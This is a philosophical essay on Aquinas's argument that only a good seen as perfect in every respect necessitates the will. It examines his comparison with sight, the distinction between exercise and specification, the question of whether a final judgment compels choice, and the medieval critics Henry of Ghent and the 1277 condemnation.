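# Whether the good an agent sees compels its choice: perfect and partial goods

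## The question and the terms it is put in

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar and theologian, held that rational beings must want whatever they see to be good from every point of view, provided that they want anything at all. They can turn down everything else, however attractive it looks, because it is good only in some respects. Aquinas needed the claim about the perfect good to explain why everybody wants to be happy, and the claim about partial goods to explain how people can be free in nearly everything they do to pursue happiness.

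The claim bears on a puzzle about choice and reasons. A woman has a job offer and concludes that accepting it is best, all things considered. Suppose that once she has reached this conclusion, she cannot decline. Then the conclusion seems to compel her, and it came from her temperament, her upbringing and what happened to her that month, none of which is up to her now. Suppose instead that she could have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons and still declined. Then declining looks irrational, and it is hard to see why anyone would want the freedom to do that. Hoffmann and Michon (2017) begin *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* with this dilemma and remark that either side threatens free will and, apparently, moral responsibility.

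Aquinas directs his argument at a possible gap in the dilemma. If the job pays well but takes up her evenings, the woman has a reason to accept it and a reason to decline it, so declining would be as much a reasoned act as accepting. His readers have disagreed ever since about whether that is enough to resolve the dilemma, given that she did in the end judge one option better.

### The will and its last end

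Aquinas calls an inclination towards something an appetite. Animals have sense appetite, by which they want things they see or smell. The will is rational appetite, the power to desire and choose what the intellect presents as good. Humans have both, and the two can conflict. Hoffmann and Michon give the example of someone with a gluten intolerance who craves a beer but rationally desires to avoid it.

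The main texts come from Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, an unfinished textbook of theology that proceeds by questions and answers objections to each. In the question called *Of The Will* he traces the difference between the two appetites to the kind of knowledge behind them. The senses take in some one thing, and the animal's appetite responds to it in a fixed way. Reason compares several things with each other, which leaves the will more than one way to go. (Talk of what "the will" does is shorthand. As Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, points out, medieval writers agreed that strictly speaking it is the person who acts, by means of intellect and will.)

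If the will is an appetite for what the intellect presents as good, nobody can will a thing unless it appears good to her in some way. Philosophers call this thesis the guise of the good, after Aquinas's phrase *sub ratione boni*. It concerns appearances, so it allows for bad choices. An alcoholic, for example, may take heavy drinking to be good and abstinence to be bad. It also allows people to will something other than what looks *best* to them, since a thing can look good in one respect and still look worse overall than the alternative. The puzzle about the job offer comes from the stronger idea that choice follows the judgment of what is best. Some philosophers dispute even the guise of the good.

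People want most things for the sake of something else. The last end is what a person wants for its own sake and for which she wants everything else. Aquinas argues in *Man's Ultimate End* that there has to be one, because the end is what starts the wanting. If every end were wanted for the sake of a further one, nothing would start the series and nobody would desire anything.

That argument shows at most that each chain of wants stops somewhere. To conclude that a person has a single last end, Aquinas also needs to show that all the chains stop at the same place. He argues that a last end must be complete. It has to satisfy all of a person's desire, and if she still wanted something outside it, it would not be last. A single last end can still have several parts. To the objection that some thinkers had named four last ends together (pleasure, tranquillity, virtue and the basic gifts of nature),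 he replies that they were treating the four as parts of one complete good.

He also thinks that people want everything they want for the sake of this end, though he recognizes that this sounds odd. Games serve no further purpose, he says, but they please and rest the player, so they belong to the player's own good. People also don't have to keep the last end in mind all day, just as a traveller doesn't have to think of the destination at every step.

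For Aquinas the last end is happiness (*beatitudo*). He holds that all people want it but disagree about what it is. Everyone has the same last end in the sense that everyone wants their own good to be complete. But some look for this completeness in riches, some in pleasure, and some elsewhere, much as everyone with a sense of taste likes what is sweet, though one prefers the sweetness of wine and another that of honey. So we can say that both the miser and the saint want happiness without settling which of them has found the right thing to want.

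An end can be either the thing wanted or the possession of it. A miser's end, for example, is both money and the possession of money. Happiness in the proper sense is a possession of this kind, and *Of The Attainment Of Happiness*, a later question of the *Summa*, defines it as the attainment of the perfect good. Happiness is not a feeling, although Aquinas thinks delight follows from it.

### Three meanings of "universal good"

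Aquinas and his translators use "the universal good", and phrases close to it, for three different things.

*Good in general* is goodness as such, the aspect under which anyone wills anything, as colour is the aspect under which anyone sees anything. A meal, a promotion and a friend's recovery all come under it, but it is not itself an object that a person could obtain.

*The perfect good* is an object, or at least the idea of one, that lacks no good and so is good from every point of view. In the question New Advent titles *The manner in which the will is moved*, Aquinas argues, by a comparison with sight, that only such an object necessarily moves the will, and he identifies it with happiness. A partial good, which the scholastics (the philosophers and theologians of the medieval universities) call a "particular good", is good in some respects and lacking in others.

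Aquinas holds that *God* is that perfect good. He argues in *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In* that the object of the will is the universal good, so nothing less can bring the will to rest. Every created thing has only a share of goodness, which it receives from elsewhere. Therefore only God can satisfy the will.

That argument starts from good in general and ends at God, and it depends heavily on the word "universal". The will can go after anything good, but it does not follow that some one object contains all the good there is, or that the will is restless until it has such an object. Sight can take in anything coloured, and nobody infers that one thing must contain all colour. Aquinas has further premises, above all that happiness must leave nothing to be desired and that creatures have their goodness from a source that has it in full. These are substantial parts of his theology,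 and the phrase "universal good" does not supply them. In *Of The Will* he combines the two meanings, good in general and an object containing all good, when he writes that the will's capacity regards "the universal and perfect good".

Different parts of Aquinas's view depend on different meanings of "good", so it helps to keep them apart. The guise of the good concerns good in general, while the claim that one kind of object compels the will concerns the perfect good. A person may also necessarily want happiness without necessarily wanting God, since she may not see that the two are connected; Aquinas says that only a direct vision of God makes the connection certain. A reader who does not believe in God can still accept that a perfectly good object would compel the will and that jobs, meals and holidays are not perfectly good. This argument for the freedom of ordinary choices requires only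 those two claims.

### Necessity with and without force

Aquinas argues that saying someone *must* want a thing need not mean they are compelled to want it, although the word suggests compulsion. He defines the necessary as what cannot not be, and distinguishes several reasons why a thing might be necessary.

Natural necessity, which he also calls absolute, comes from a thing's own nature. For example, the three angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles, and nothing outside the triangle causes this.

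The necessity of an end arises when someone cannot reach a goal, or cannot reach it as well, without a certain means. Food is necessary for life in this way, and a horse for a journey. A person who wants to cross the sea has to want a ship, but only on the condition that she wants to cross. Hoffmann and Michon observe that she remains free not to take the ship because she can give up the crossing. Happiness is the one end nobody can give up, so a person wills with the same necessity whatever she understands to be indispensable to it.

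Coercion occurs when an outside agent forces a thing against its inclination. The stock example is a stone thrown upward. In the physics of the time, a stone tends by nature towards the centre of the earth, so it follows its own inclination when it falls and suffers violence when it is thrown upward. Andrews notes in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo* that the stone's movement is necessary in both cases but coerced only when it is thrown.

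Guards can drag a man to prison, but dragging him cannot make him will to go, because to will something is to be inclined to it of one's own accord. Nor can force make a stone rise by its own inclination. Aquinas therefore considers a coerced act of will a contradiction in terms, but he holds that an act of will can be naturally necessary, as the desire for happiness is. The will holds to happiness by its nature, just as the intellect by its nature holds to the first principles of reasoning.

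Aquinas draws here on Augustine, the fifth-century bishop whose authority carried great weight with medieval theologians. An objector cites Augustine as saying that nothing necessary is voluntary. Aquinas answers that Augustine meant the necessity of coercion, and that the same chapter accepts that natural necessity leaves the will free. He also takes from Augustine the claim that all people desire happiness, and adds that if this desire were contingent, at least a few people would lack it. This is weak evidence, since a desire could be universal without being necessary. A better argument is that happiness is good in every respect, so there is no reason to reject it.

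The desire for happiness is necessary, but it is also called free because the person is its source in a particular way. Hoffmann and Michon set out three conditions that Aquinas places on a fully voluntary act. Its origin must lie within the agent, which is true even of a falling stone. The agent must know of some end, as a lion does when it sees a deer and recognises prey. And the agent must understand the end *as* an end and grasp how other things lead to it, which only a rational being can do. A person's desire for happiness can satisfy all three conditions, and none of them requires that she could have desired something else.

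Free choice (*liberum arbitrium*) is the power to choose among alternatives, which is narrower than willing without coercion. English versions often translate the phrase as "free will". Wang (2008) resists this in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will* because the Latin does not contain the word for will and leaves open where the freedom lies. Wang quotes Aquinas as saying that we are free because we can take one thing while refusing another. Choice in this sense is about means and never about the last end, so Aquinas concedes that the desire for happiness is not among the acts of which we are masters. That desire is free only in the broad sense of being uncoerced.

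The narrow sense matters most for morals. Aquinas says that without free choice, advice, commands, rewards and punishments would be pointless. He also thinks a choice can be free even if none of the alternatives is bad. God, in his view, cannot do evil but still chose freely whether to create a world.

Interpreters who agree on all this can still disagree about whether Aquinas is a compatibilist, meaning someone who thinks that an agent can be free and responsible even when she could not do otherwise. Andrews says he is, and Hoffmann and Michon deny it. Much of the disagreement arises because Andrews is talking about the broad freedom of the will, while Hoffmann and Michon are talking about free choice. Both sides hold that for Aquinas moral responsibility depends on alternatives.

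*Free Choice*, a Thomas Aquinas College lecture on Aquinas, argues that the will's fixed desire for happiness gives people control over their other desires, in answer to the worry that a will with no fixed desire would be freer. A person who wants the whole good can ask whether any partial good is enough, whereas without that standard she would follow whatever urge she had at the moment. This argument explains how she can decline a partial good, but it does not yet show that her final decision is up to her.

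### Intellectualists and voluntarists

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Free Will*, medieval thinkers agreed that people act freely at least sometimes, but disagreed about how they can. Strict intellectualism is the view that acts of the intellect fully account for every act of the will. Voluntarism is the view that acts of the intellect do not fully account for some acts of the will.

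Historians often use the two labels more loosely. Hoffmann calls a theory intellectualist if it explains free agency *mainly* by the intellect and voluntarist if it explains it mainly by the will, and he warns that the labels can oversimplify. He counts Aquinas as an intellectualist on this loose definition, but also argues that every medieval thinker in the book, including Aquinas, at least implicitly concedes that cognition cannot fully explain a free choice. If that is right, Aquinas is not an intellectualist in the strict sense.

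The two camps formed in the early 1270s, in the last years of Aquinas's life. Church condemnations of 1277, which covered some intellectualist propositions, drove them further apart. Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109), a Benedictine monk and archbishop, wrote on freedom well before the camps formed. Hoffmann's book classes Henry of Ghent (died 1293), a master of theology at Paris, and the Franciscans John Duns Scotus (about 1266–1308) and William of Ockham (about 1287–1347) as voluntarists. Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit, took up the same questions three centuries after Aquinas.

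Much of the argument among these writers and their modern readers concerns particular cases: a patient who weighs health against pleasure, a person in front of two equally good options, an angel who chose wrongly with a clear mind. Each case tests the argument that only a perfect good compels the will. The cases differ in how good the object is or how clearly the chooser sees it. Hoffmann compares the angel's case to the thought experiments of philosophers today, because an angel's first choice involves no body, passion or bad habit, so whatever went wrong has to lie in the thinking or the willing.

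## An object good in every respect: Aquinas's main argument

Aquinas sets out his main argument in an article of the *Summa* on whether the will's object moves it of necessity. Like every article in the book, it opens with objections, and in New Advent's translation all three are arguments that it does. One is that whatever suffices to move a thing moves it necessarily, and the object moves the will. Another is that the intellect cannot help responding to its object, and the will should be no different. The third is that we necessarily want the end, and we want the means because of it, so we must necessarily want the means too.

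If any of these objections succeeded, the woman with the job offer would have no choice about it once she saw that it was good. Aquinas counters them with Aristotle's remark that rational powers are directed to opposites, then begins his own answer with a distinction.

### Whether to will, and what to will

Aquinas had drawn the distinction one question earlier, in *Of That Which Moves The Will*, using sight as his example. Sight is sometimes seeing and sometimes not, and when it sees, it sometimes sees white and sometimes black. We therefore have to explain both why a power acts at all and why its act has one object rather than another. Aquinas calls the first exercise and the second specification. *Treatise on Action*, a set of notes on this part of the *Summa*, uses W for willing, so that exercise is the difference between W and ~W, and specification is the difference between Wp, Wq and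 Wr.

The intellect accounts for specification, because it presents something to the will as good. The will itself accounts for exercise, Aquinas argues, because it has the widest object. It is directed at good in general, which includes particular goods such as seeing colours and knowing truths. He thinks the power with the wider end sets the others to work, as a commander responsible for the order of a whole army gives orders to a captain responsible for one company. This is why a person can decide to look at something, think it through or stop.

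Aquinas concludes that no object can compel exercise. An object affects the will only while a person is thinking of it, and she has the power not to think of it, whatever it is. This reason is more convincing if we add that thinking about even a perfect good is itself only a partial good. Wang quotes a later article in which Aquinas says that reason can see good in not willing and not acting, as well as in willing and acting. For example, someone could put off thinking about a perfect good because she needed sleep.

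A person's power to direct her thinking cannot extend to every thought she has. To direct her thinking she must will to do so, and to will anything she must already have thought of something. In *The Will*, a newer translation of the question in *Of The Will*, an objector concludes that the series would go back for ever. Aquinas replies that it stops at a thought, because every act of will needs a thought before it but a thought need not follow an act of will. He makes a similar point about a sick man who wants to get well, considers how, and decides on a doctor. The man did not always want to get well, so something must have started him wanting it, and Aquinas traces the first start to God. On this account a person controls whether she continues a thought but not whether it first occurs to her.

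### The comparison with sight

Setting exercise aside, some objects compel the will and others do not. To tell which do, Aquinas asks under what aspect an object moves a power. Visible things move sight under the aspect of colour. If something coloured is in front of a person's eyes, she necessarily sees it unless she turns her eyes away, which is a matter of exercise. But if the thing is coloured only in part, like a window pane with a painted border, she does not necessarily see it, since she may be looking at the clear part.

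Good stands to the will as colour stands to sight. An object that is "good universally and from every point of view" is like the thing coloured all over, and the will tends to it of necessity "if it wills anything at all". Anything else is like the painted pane. With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. An object moves the will only under the aspect of good.
2. An object settles what a power does, given that the power acts, if and only if it presents in every respect the aspect under which it moves that power.
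3. So if a person has before her an object that is good from every point of view, and she wills anything at all, she wills that object. She cannot will its opposite.
4. The lack of any good whatever counts as a non-good.
5. So only an object that lacks nothing is good from every point of view, and this is happiness.
6. Every other good lacks something, and to that extent a person can regard it as a non-good.
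7. She can set aside what she can regard as a non-good, and she can also approve it, because it is still good in some respect.
8. So no partial good moves the will of necessity.

The reason given in step 3 is weaker than the conclusion it supports. A person can fail to will a thing in two ways. She can will against it, actively rejecting it (*nolle*), or she can simply not will it, withholding any act towards it (*non velle*). The notes in *Treatise on Action* use W~p and ~Wp for these. If happiness has no bad side, nobody has a ground for willing against it. But this doesn't explain why she couldn't withhold any act towards happiness and will to go for a walk instead.

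Aquinas answers this elsewhere. He holds that people want everything for the sake of the last end, so a person who wills the walk is already willing her own happiness. Step 3 is correct as it stands if we add this premise. Otherwise, the argument shows only that nobody can will against happiness, and Duns Scotus later attacked the stronger claim that we must positively will it. A few lines later in this article, Aquinas also writes that the will "cannot not-will" a perfect good. This must be read with the same condition, "if it wills anything at all", or it would contradict what he has just said about exercise.

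### Sufficient movers and the will's whole capacity

One objection was that a sufficient mover moves necessarily. Aquinas accepts this principle, but he counts an object as a sufficient mover of a power only if it has the relevant aspect, which for the will is goodness, in every respect. If the woman takes the job because it pays well, the pay explains her choice. But the job is not a sufficient mover in Aquinas's sense, because it also takes up her evenings. So an object can explain an act without ruling out the alternatives. Much of Aquinas's case for free choice depends on this distinction.

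Aquinas had already answered the same objection in an earlier part of the *Summa*, without mentioning sight. In *Whether the will desires of necessity, whatever it desires*, from the online Christian classics library CCEL, he says that a mover causes movement necessarily when its power exceeds the movable thing, so that the thing's "entire capacity is subject to the mover". *The Will* translates the phrase as the totality of the thing's "possibilities". This is roughly like a swimmer in a river, who is carried downstream if the current is stronger than any stroke she can make, but can still swim elsewhere if it is weaker, even though it pushes her. The will's capacity extends to the universal and perfect good. No individual good takes up all of that capacity, so none moves the will of necessity.

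The argument from sight is based on what the object lacks, while the argument from capacity is based on what the person can still want besides the object. These are usually the same thing. The lost evenings are a defect of the job, and the woman can still want them. The argument from capacity has the advantage of explaining what would draw her away from the job, namely other goods.

Being able to want many things does not by itself make an agent free. A dog can want many things too, but for Aquinas it lacks the reason to compare them. He makes a related point in reply to the objection that evil lies outside the will's scope, so the will must accept any good on offer. Aquinas agrees that the will tends to things only as good, but replies that good is of many kinds, so the will is not bound to one of them.

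### First principles and what happiness requires

The objection about the intellect assumes that the intellect must accept every proposition presented to it. Aquinas thinks this depends on the proposition. Some propositions are first principles, such as that a whole is greater than its part, and anyone who understands them accepts them. Others, such as that it is raining in Paris, could be false even if all the first principles were true, so the principles don't force anyone to accept them. Denying a theorem means denying the principles it follows from, so the intellect must accept it, but only after seeing the proof. A beginner in geometry who has not followed the proof about the angles of a triangle can still doubt the theorem.

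In matters of action, happiness serves as a first principle. This particular job is like the rain in Paris, because a person can be happy without it, while a good that nobody could be happy without would be like the theorem. If happiness requires a good G, then giving up G means giving up happiness, so a person who necessarily wants happiness and sees that it requires G will necessarily want G as well.

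This also answers the objection about means. A person who necessarily wills an end necessarily wills a means to it only if the means is indispensable and she recognises that it is. Wang quotes Aquinas as saying of indispensable means that "they are not always considered in that light."

Aquinas gives existing and living as examples of goods that happiness requires, and in *Disputed Question About Evil* he adds understanding. Nobody can be happy without existing, for instance. But existing and living are partial goods, so step 8 needs a qualification. No partial good moves the will of necessity *by its own goodness*, though a few move it of necessity because happiness requires them.

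Two of Aquinas's statements seem to conflict here. In the article just before, he lists existence, life and knowledge of the truth among the things we want naturally, but he also says that good in general includes many particular goods "to none of which is the will determined". The best way to reconcile these statements is to say that a person wants existence and life necessarily only as conditions of happiness, and that this does not commit her to any particular way of securing them. *Treatise on Action* similarly holds, in its notes, that we naturally want life and society with others but do not naturally want any wholly determinate good. A sick person who wants to live may still turn down a particular medicine. A martyr also fits this reading, as long as she believes that the happiness she wants lies beyond this life, since she is then not giving up anything that it requires.

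### Why God does not compel the will in this life

Aquinas holds that God is the perfect good, so his argument seems to imply that anybody who thinks of God is unable to will anything else instead. Yet many people who think of God do will other things.

Aquinas's answer uses the comparison with theorems. An object moves the will according to how the intellect presents it, so a perfect good that a person knows imperfectly can look to her like a partial one. In the article on CCEL, he says that some goods have a necessary connection with happiness because through them people hold fast to God. Until the vision of God makes that connection certain, the will does not necessarily hold to God or to those goods. The believer is like a student who has read the theorem but not yet seen the proof. She may accept on faith that God is her happiness and still find that prayer is dull, or that a commandment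 forbids something she would enjoy. *Treatise on Action* concludes that the rule about partial goods applies even to God, as people know him in this life. Aquinas says that the blessed, who see God, love him necessarily.

Step 3 must therefore concern objects that the person *sees* as good from every point of view. This makes sense of her freedom towards God, but it raises a question about the opposite error. Suppose someone is so in love, or so devoted to a cause, that she sees nothing lacking in the person or cause. By the same reasoning, that object should compel her, although it is imperfect. Aquinas would have to reply that she can still notice what it lacks. Wang quotes the text he would need, which makes the strong claim that in any particular good, reason can consider both the good it has and the good it lacks.

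*De veritate EN 185*, part of an earlier work by Aquinas, distinguishes between an object that moves the will by attracting it and an agent that acts on the will directly. A certain good, as an object, moves the will with necessity but without forcing it. God, who made the will, can also act on it directly as an agent and incline it, which no creature can do, but even God cannot force it.

In the *Summa* an objector argues that nobody can resist God. Aquinas replies that God wills both that a thing happens and how it happens, and moves each thing in the way that suits its nature. The will is by nature open to many things, so its movement remains contingent, except where it wills something naturally. Hoffmann and Michon object that Aquinas does not explain how a human will could will anything other than what God wills it to will, given that no human being can frustrate God's will. The problem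 is serious, but it does not specifically concern partial goods, since it would arise in the same way if every object in the world were perfect.

### Is sight a fair model?

The comparison with sight makes the argument easy to follow, but it fits the will badly in some places. In the example of the pane with the painted border, a person sees the border if it is in view and her eyes are open. To avoid seeing it, she has to look at the clear glass instead. But Aquinas has said that turning one's eyes away belongs to exercise. If looking at the clear glass is only a small case of turning one's eyes away, then the example would show that we are free towards partial goods in the same way as towards perfect ones, by attending to something else. It would not illustrate a freedom of specification.

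Aquinas could say that a person who looks at the clear part of the pane is still looking at the pane, while a person who turns away is not. This difference is real for the will. The woman who declines the job because of her evenings is still thinking about the job, and she wills against it because of something true of it. The comparison with sight makes Aquinas's case look weaker than it is, because the uncoloured part of a thing gives the eye nothing to see, while a lack of good can give a person a reason to refuse. In the article about choice that Wang quotes, Aquinas says that such a lack "has the aspect of bad".

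In another respect, the comparison with sight makes Aquinas's case look stronger than it is. A person decides where to look, and on Aquinas's own theory she does so by her will. We can easily understand how sight avoids the coloured part of a thing because we imagine someone directing it. But no further power directs the will when it avoids the good side of an object. The will has to get the intellect to consider the bad side, and it can do that only if the intellect has already presented that act of consideration as good.

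In *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, Dewan raises this problem in response to a paper by David Gallagher, who holds that the will must control the knowledge on which a choice depends. Dewan asks whether this view leads to an infinite regress of acts of intellect and acts of will. Aquinas's reply about the first thought stops the regress by appealing to a thought that the person did not will to have, so it leaves open how far the later steps were up to her.

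None of this refutes the argument, because the comparison with sight only illustrates step 2, the principle about sufficient movers. The argument depends on that principle, and the case for it has to come from what reason can do with an object.

### Coloured all over and every colour

Another worry is that the argument relies only on the word "universal" to get from good in general to a perfect good, as the argument that only God can satisfy the will seemed to do. *Of That Which Moves The Will* contains another case, where Aquinas says that God alone can cause the will because the will is ordered to the universal good and a particular cause cannot give a universal inclination. That inference also depends on his wider theology.

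The main argument is stronger because it distinguishes good in general from the perfect good. Good in general appears in step 1, and the perfect good appears only in step 3, as an object that is good in every respect.

The comparison with sight does, however, blur a smaller distinction, between being coloured all over and having every colour. A wall that is red all over is coloured in every respect, and on Aquinas's account a person looking at it has to see it, even though it is not also blue. By analogy, an object that was good all over, such as a flawless cup of tea, should compel the will even if it did not contain every good. Aquinas doesn't want that result, and step 4 prevents it by counting the lack of *any* good as a non-good. The tea is then not good from every point of view, because it lacks the good of a walk or a friendship.

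Step 4 is plausible wherever choosing one good means giving up another. If drinking the tea means missing the walk, that is a fair reason against the tea. The step is less plausible when the smaller good requires giving up nothing. Suppose the tea is excellent, free and already on the table, and drinking it interferes with nothing. It still lacks what friendship has, but this seems a very odd reason not to drink it. Aquinas could appeal to exercise and say that the person need not think about the tea. Or he could say that drinking it always has some drawback, if only the effort of lifting the cup. The second reply is probably right about most actual choices, but it makes the argument depend on the drawbacks of goods and not simply on their being finite.

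The argument from capacity raises a similar question, because it says that the will's capacity is directed at "the universal and perfect good". On the weaker reading, this means that the will can want anything good, which implies nothing about a single object that contains every good. A single job still does not include everything the woman can want, so the argument still supports the negative conclusion that no individual good compels the will. But it no longer suggests that something exists that would fill the will's whole capacity.

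### From "lacking" to "refusable"

The step from 6 to 7 matters most for ordinary choices. A person can regard a partial good as lacking something, and Aquinas concludes that she can set it aside. Wang calls the underlying claim about reason huge, since it covers any concrete thing, not only finely balanced choices. On Wang's reading, a person who sets a good aside takes up a reasonable point of view and acts on one of the reasons that reason has supplied. If this is right, refusing something good is not always irrational.

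But "can regard" is ambiguous. It may mean that the object has a deficient side that somebody could notice, which follows from its being a partial good. Or it may mean that this person, in her present state, can notice the deficient side and treat it as a reason. This second claim does not follow, and Aquinas himself describes cases that tell against it. An angry man sees revenge as fitting, though he would not if he were calm. Passion can even take away the use of reason entirely, and then, Aquinas says, a man follows his impulses of necessity, as animals do. If passion does not go that far, Aquinas thinks reason keeps some freedom and the man can hold himself back. How much freedom he keeps depends on his condition, but revenge is an equally imperfect good whether he is angry or calm. Gallagher, whom Wang quotes, concludes that if people had no control over how goods appear to them, they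 would not be free in choosing among them.

Even if the person notices the lack, it is not clear that she can act on it. The woman may see that the job will take up her evenings and still find that the salary matters more to her. If people necessarily choose what seems better to them on the whole, she will necessarily take the job, even though it is only better than the alternative and not good in every respect. Such an object cannot compel her *by itself*, according to Aquinas's principle about sufficient movers, but here it would compel her together with her comparison of it with the alternative.

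Hoffmann and Michon raise this difficulty about a parallel passage in Aquinas's commentary on a logical work by Aristotle. An opponent in that passage says that the will can no more turn away from what seems good than reason can refuse to accept what seems true. Aquinas answers that particular goods, such as eating this food or abstaining from it, do not move the will by necessity. Hoffmann and Michon point out that this doesn't rule out that the deliberation leading to eating rather than abstaining is itself determined. They believe that Aquinas can meet the difficulty by using other parts of his theory of practical reasoning.

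In this article, Aquinas asks only whether the will's *object* moves it of necessity. If we grant the qualification about goods that happiness requires, his argument gives good grounds for saying that a partial good does not. A critic can accept this and still hold that the person's final judgment about the object moves the will of necessity.

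## Health or pleasure: whether the final judgment compels the choice

Aquinas looks more closely at the person's judgment in question 6 of *On Evil*, which Richard Regan translated in 2003. It is a disputed question, the written form of a university debate, about whether human beings choose freely or of necessity. Twenty-four objections favour necessity. Aquinas calls that view heretical, because nobody earns merit or blame for what he could not avoid. He also counts it among the oddest opinions in philosophy, and says it undermines moral philosophy just as denying motion undermines natural science. So he did not want his own theory to imply that we choose of necessity, whether or not it does.

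He begins with the difference between natural things and thinking ones. Fire has a single form, so it always heats. An architect, however, may think of a house in general. That idea covers both square and round houses, and since no single house exhausts it, his will can incline to either. Similarly, no single course of action exhausts what a person understands by "good".

Aquinas holds that a person is moved towards something only if she sees it as both good and suitable in the particular case. A patient can agree that a strict diet is excellent and still feel no inclination to start one. So an object settles what she wills only if it is good and suitable in every particular respect she could think of. Most things are not. Aquinas gives the example of something that is good for health but not for enjoyment. If a doctor tells the patient to give up sweets, she has a reason to obey, because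 it would improve her health, and a reason not to, because she enjoys them.

### How one side comes to prevail

The patient will do one or the other, and Aquinas gives three ways this can happen. First, one consideration may outweigh the other, as when someone prefers what is useful for health to what is useful for pleasure. In that case, he says, reason moves the will. Second, the person may think of one circumstance and not another, often because an opportunity has come up. If a friend opens a box of chocolates, the patient may think about the taste and not about his blood sugar. Third, the person's disposition may favour one side. Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark that how an end appears to someone depends on that person's disposition, and observes that an angry man and a calm man respond differently to the same object, as a sick man and a healthy man do to the same food.

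He explains that some dispositions, such as the desire to exist, are natural and beyond a person's control, and these make the will act of necessity. Other dispositions need not compel it, because people can change their emotions and, with more difficulty, their habits. The angry man can calm down and then reconsider the matter.

Aquinas treats one-sided attention similarly in his reply to the fifteenth objection. He argues that even a cause sufficient to make someone will a thing can fail to do so, because the will can obstruct it, either by removing the thought that makes the thing attractive or by considering that the thing is not good in some respect. For example, the patient can stop looking at the chocolates, or he can remember his blood sugar.

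He will not always manage it. Hoffmann and Michon quote a related text in which Aquinas says that people cannot be on their guard continuously, because the mind has other things to attend to and needs rest. Over a long enough period they will commit some sin, although they could have avoided each one with effort. Similarly, a dieter will almost certainly eat something sweet this year, although he could have refused any particular sweet.

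The case where health simply outweighs pleasure is harder for Aquinas. The patient has no anger to get over, has considered both sides without overlooking anything, and finds that his health matters more to him. Aquinas does not explain separately how this man could still choose the sweets. If the man could not, careful thought would leave him less free than anger does.

### From the object to the judgment

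In the *Summa* article *Whether man chooses of necessity or freely*, an objector generalises the difficulty. He argues that choice follows reason's judgment about what to do, and that reason makes some judgments necessarily because their premises are necessary, so choice seems to follow necessarily too. On this view the patient's final judgment compels him, even though neither health nor pleasure does.

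The final judgment is the one that closes deliberation. While the woman with the job offer is still deciding, she may think that the job has many advantages and then consider her evenings. Her final judgment is that, all things considered, she should accept. This judgment is distinct from the dictate of her conscience. Hoffmann and Michon point out that, for Aquinas, a man whose conscience forbids some pleasure can keep deliberating about what makes it worthwhile. He may finally judge that he should have it, so people who act against their consciences are not necessarily acting against their final judgments.

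Hoffmann and Michon put the case for intellectual determinism in three steps. They consider X at a time *t*₁, between her final judgment at *t*₀ and her choice at *t*₂.

- R1. It is not up to X at *t*₁ to prevent this: if she finally judges at *t*₀ that A is to be done, she will choose at *t*₂ to do A.
- R2. It is not up to X at *t*₁ to prevent her having finally judged at *t*₀ that A is to be done.
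- R3. Therefore it is not up to X at *t*₁ to avoid choosing at *t*₂ to do A.

R1 expresses the intellectualist's link between judgment and choice, and R2 expresses the fact that nobody can change the past. Let J stand for the judgment, C for the choice, and N*p* for "*p* is true and X cannot prevent it". The inference also needs the rule that N(J → C) and NJ together imply NC. Philosophers today use the same form of reasoning in the Consequence Argument, which concludes that nobody could do otherwise if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything we do. According to Hoffmann and Michon, Aquinas accepts the rule when he discusses God's foreknowledge and God's will, so he cannot avoid R3 by rejecting the rule.

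But R3 is weaker than it looks, because R2 holds for every past act, including free ones. A man who freely signs a contract on Monday cannot make it true on Tuesday that he never signed it. The argument therefore rules out only the freedom to depart from a verdict after reaching it. To show that the choice was never up to X, the determinist must also show that she had no control over the verdict when she reached it. A defender of free choice can either deny R1 and say that people can choose against their final judgments, or accept R1 and say that their final judgments are up to them.

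### Henry of Ghent and the condemnation of 1277

Henry of Ghent, who denied R1, was among the thirteenth-century critics who accused Aquinas of intellectual determinism. In Hoffmann and Michon's reconstruction, this reading of Aquinas starts from the claim that the intellect does not control its own acts. It does not decide whether a person understands something or finds it convincing. If acts of the intellect fully account for acts of the will, the will has no control either. Aquinas could reply that the will can turn the intellect's attention from one thing to another, but on this reading, the will does so only because of what the intellect has already judged.

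The church authorities in Paris also opposed views like R1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, the bishop of Paris, Stephen Tempier, prohibited the teaching of 219 theses on 7 March 1277, three years after Aquinas died. Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts 16 that concern the will and its freedom. The blog Assorted Retorts (2021) copies a translation of several from an anthology of medieval philosophy. One is that the will necessarily pursues what reason firmly holds and "cannot abstain from that which reason dictates", and that this necessity is not compulsion but the nature of the will. The first part is very nearly R1, and the second resembles what Aquinas says about the desire for happiness, though he does not say it about choices.

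According to Williams, another prohibited thesis was that the soul can do otherwise *only* because reason can know opposites. This is closer to Aquinas's view, which bases free choice on reason's ability to compare things but also gives the will a part in directing thought. It is unclear whether Tempier had Aquinas in mind, because the theses were under discussion in the faculty of arts and Aquinas was a theologian. Historians still disagree about the targets. *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism* (Hoffmann 2020) discusses this prohibition together with one from 1270 and another from 1277. The condemnations are evidence of what churchmen considered dangerous, but they do not settle whether R1 is true.

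In Henry's own view, reason is necessary but subordinate. According to De Wulf's *History of Medieval Philosophy*, he compares reason to a servant who walks ahead of his master with a torch. The master needs the servant to see the road, but the master decides which way to go. *Henry of Ghent on the Primacy of the Will*, a translation of one of Henry's disputed questions, opens with the opposing Aristotelian argument that practical reason is the first mover in whatever the will does.

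The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry of Ghent* describes reason, in Henry's view, as a cause *sine qua non*. Nobody can will what she does not know, but she need not choose what her reason judges best. This view seems to conflict with Aristotle's principle that whatever moves is moved by something else. Henry replies that the principle does not apply to spiritual powers as it does to material ones, and he thinks the will can move itself.

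In 1285 the Paris masters of theology accepted the formula that if reason is right, the will is also right. This posed some difficulty for Henry's view, because it suggests that a bad choice always involves a bad judgment. Henry replied that the formula describes two things that occur together and does not make one the cause of the other. He could thus accept it and still deny that reason determines the will.

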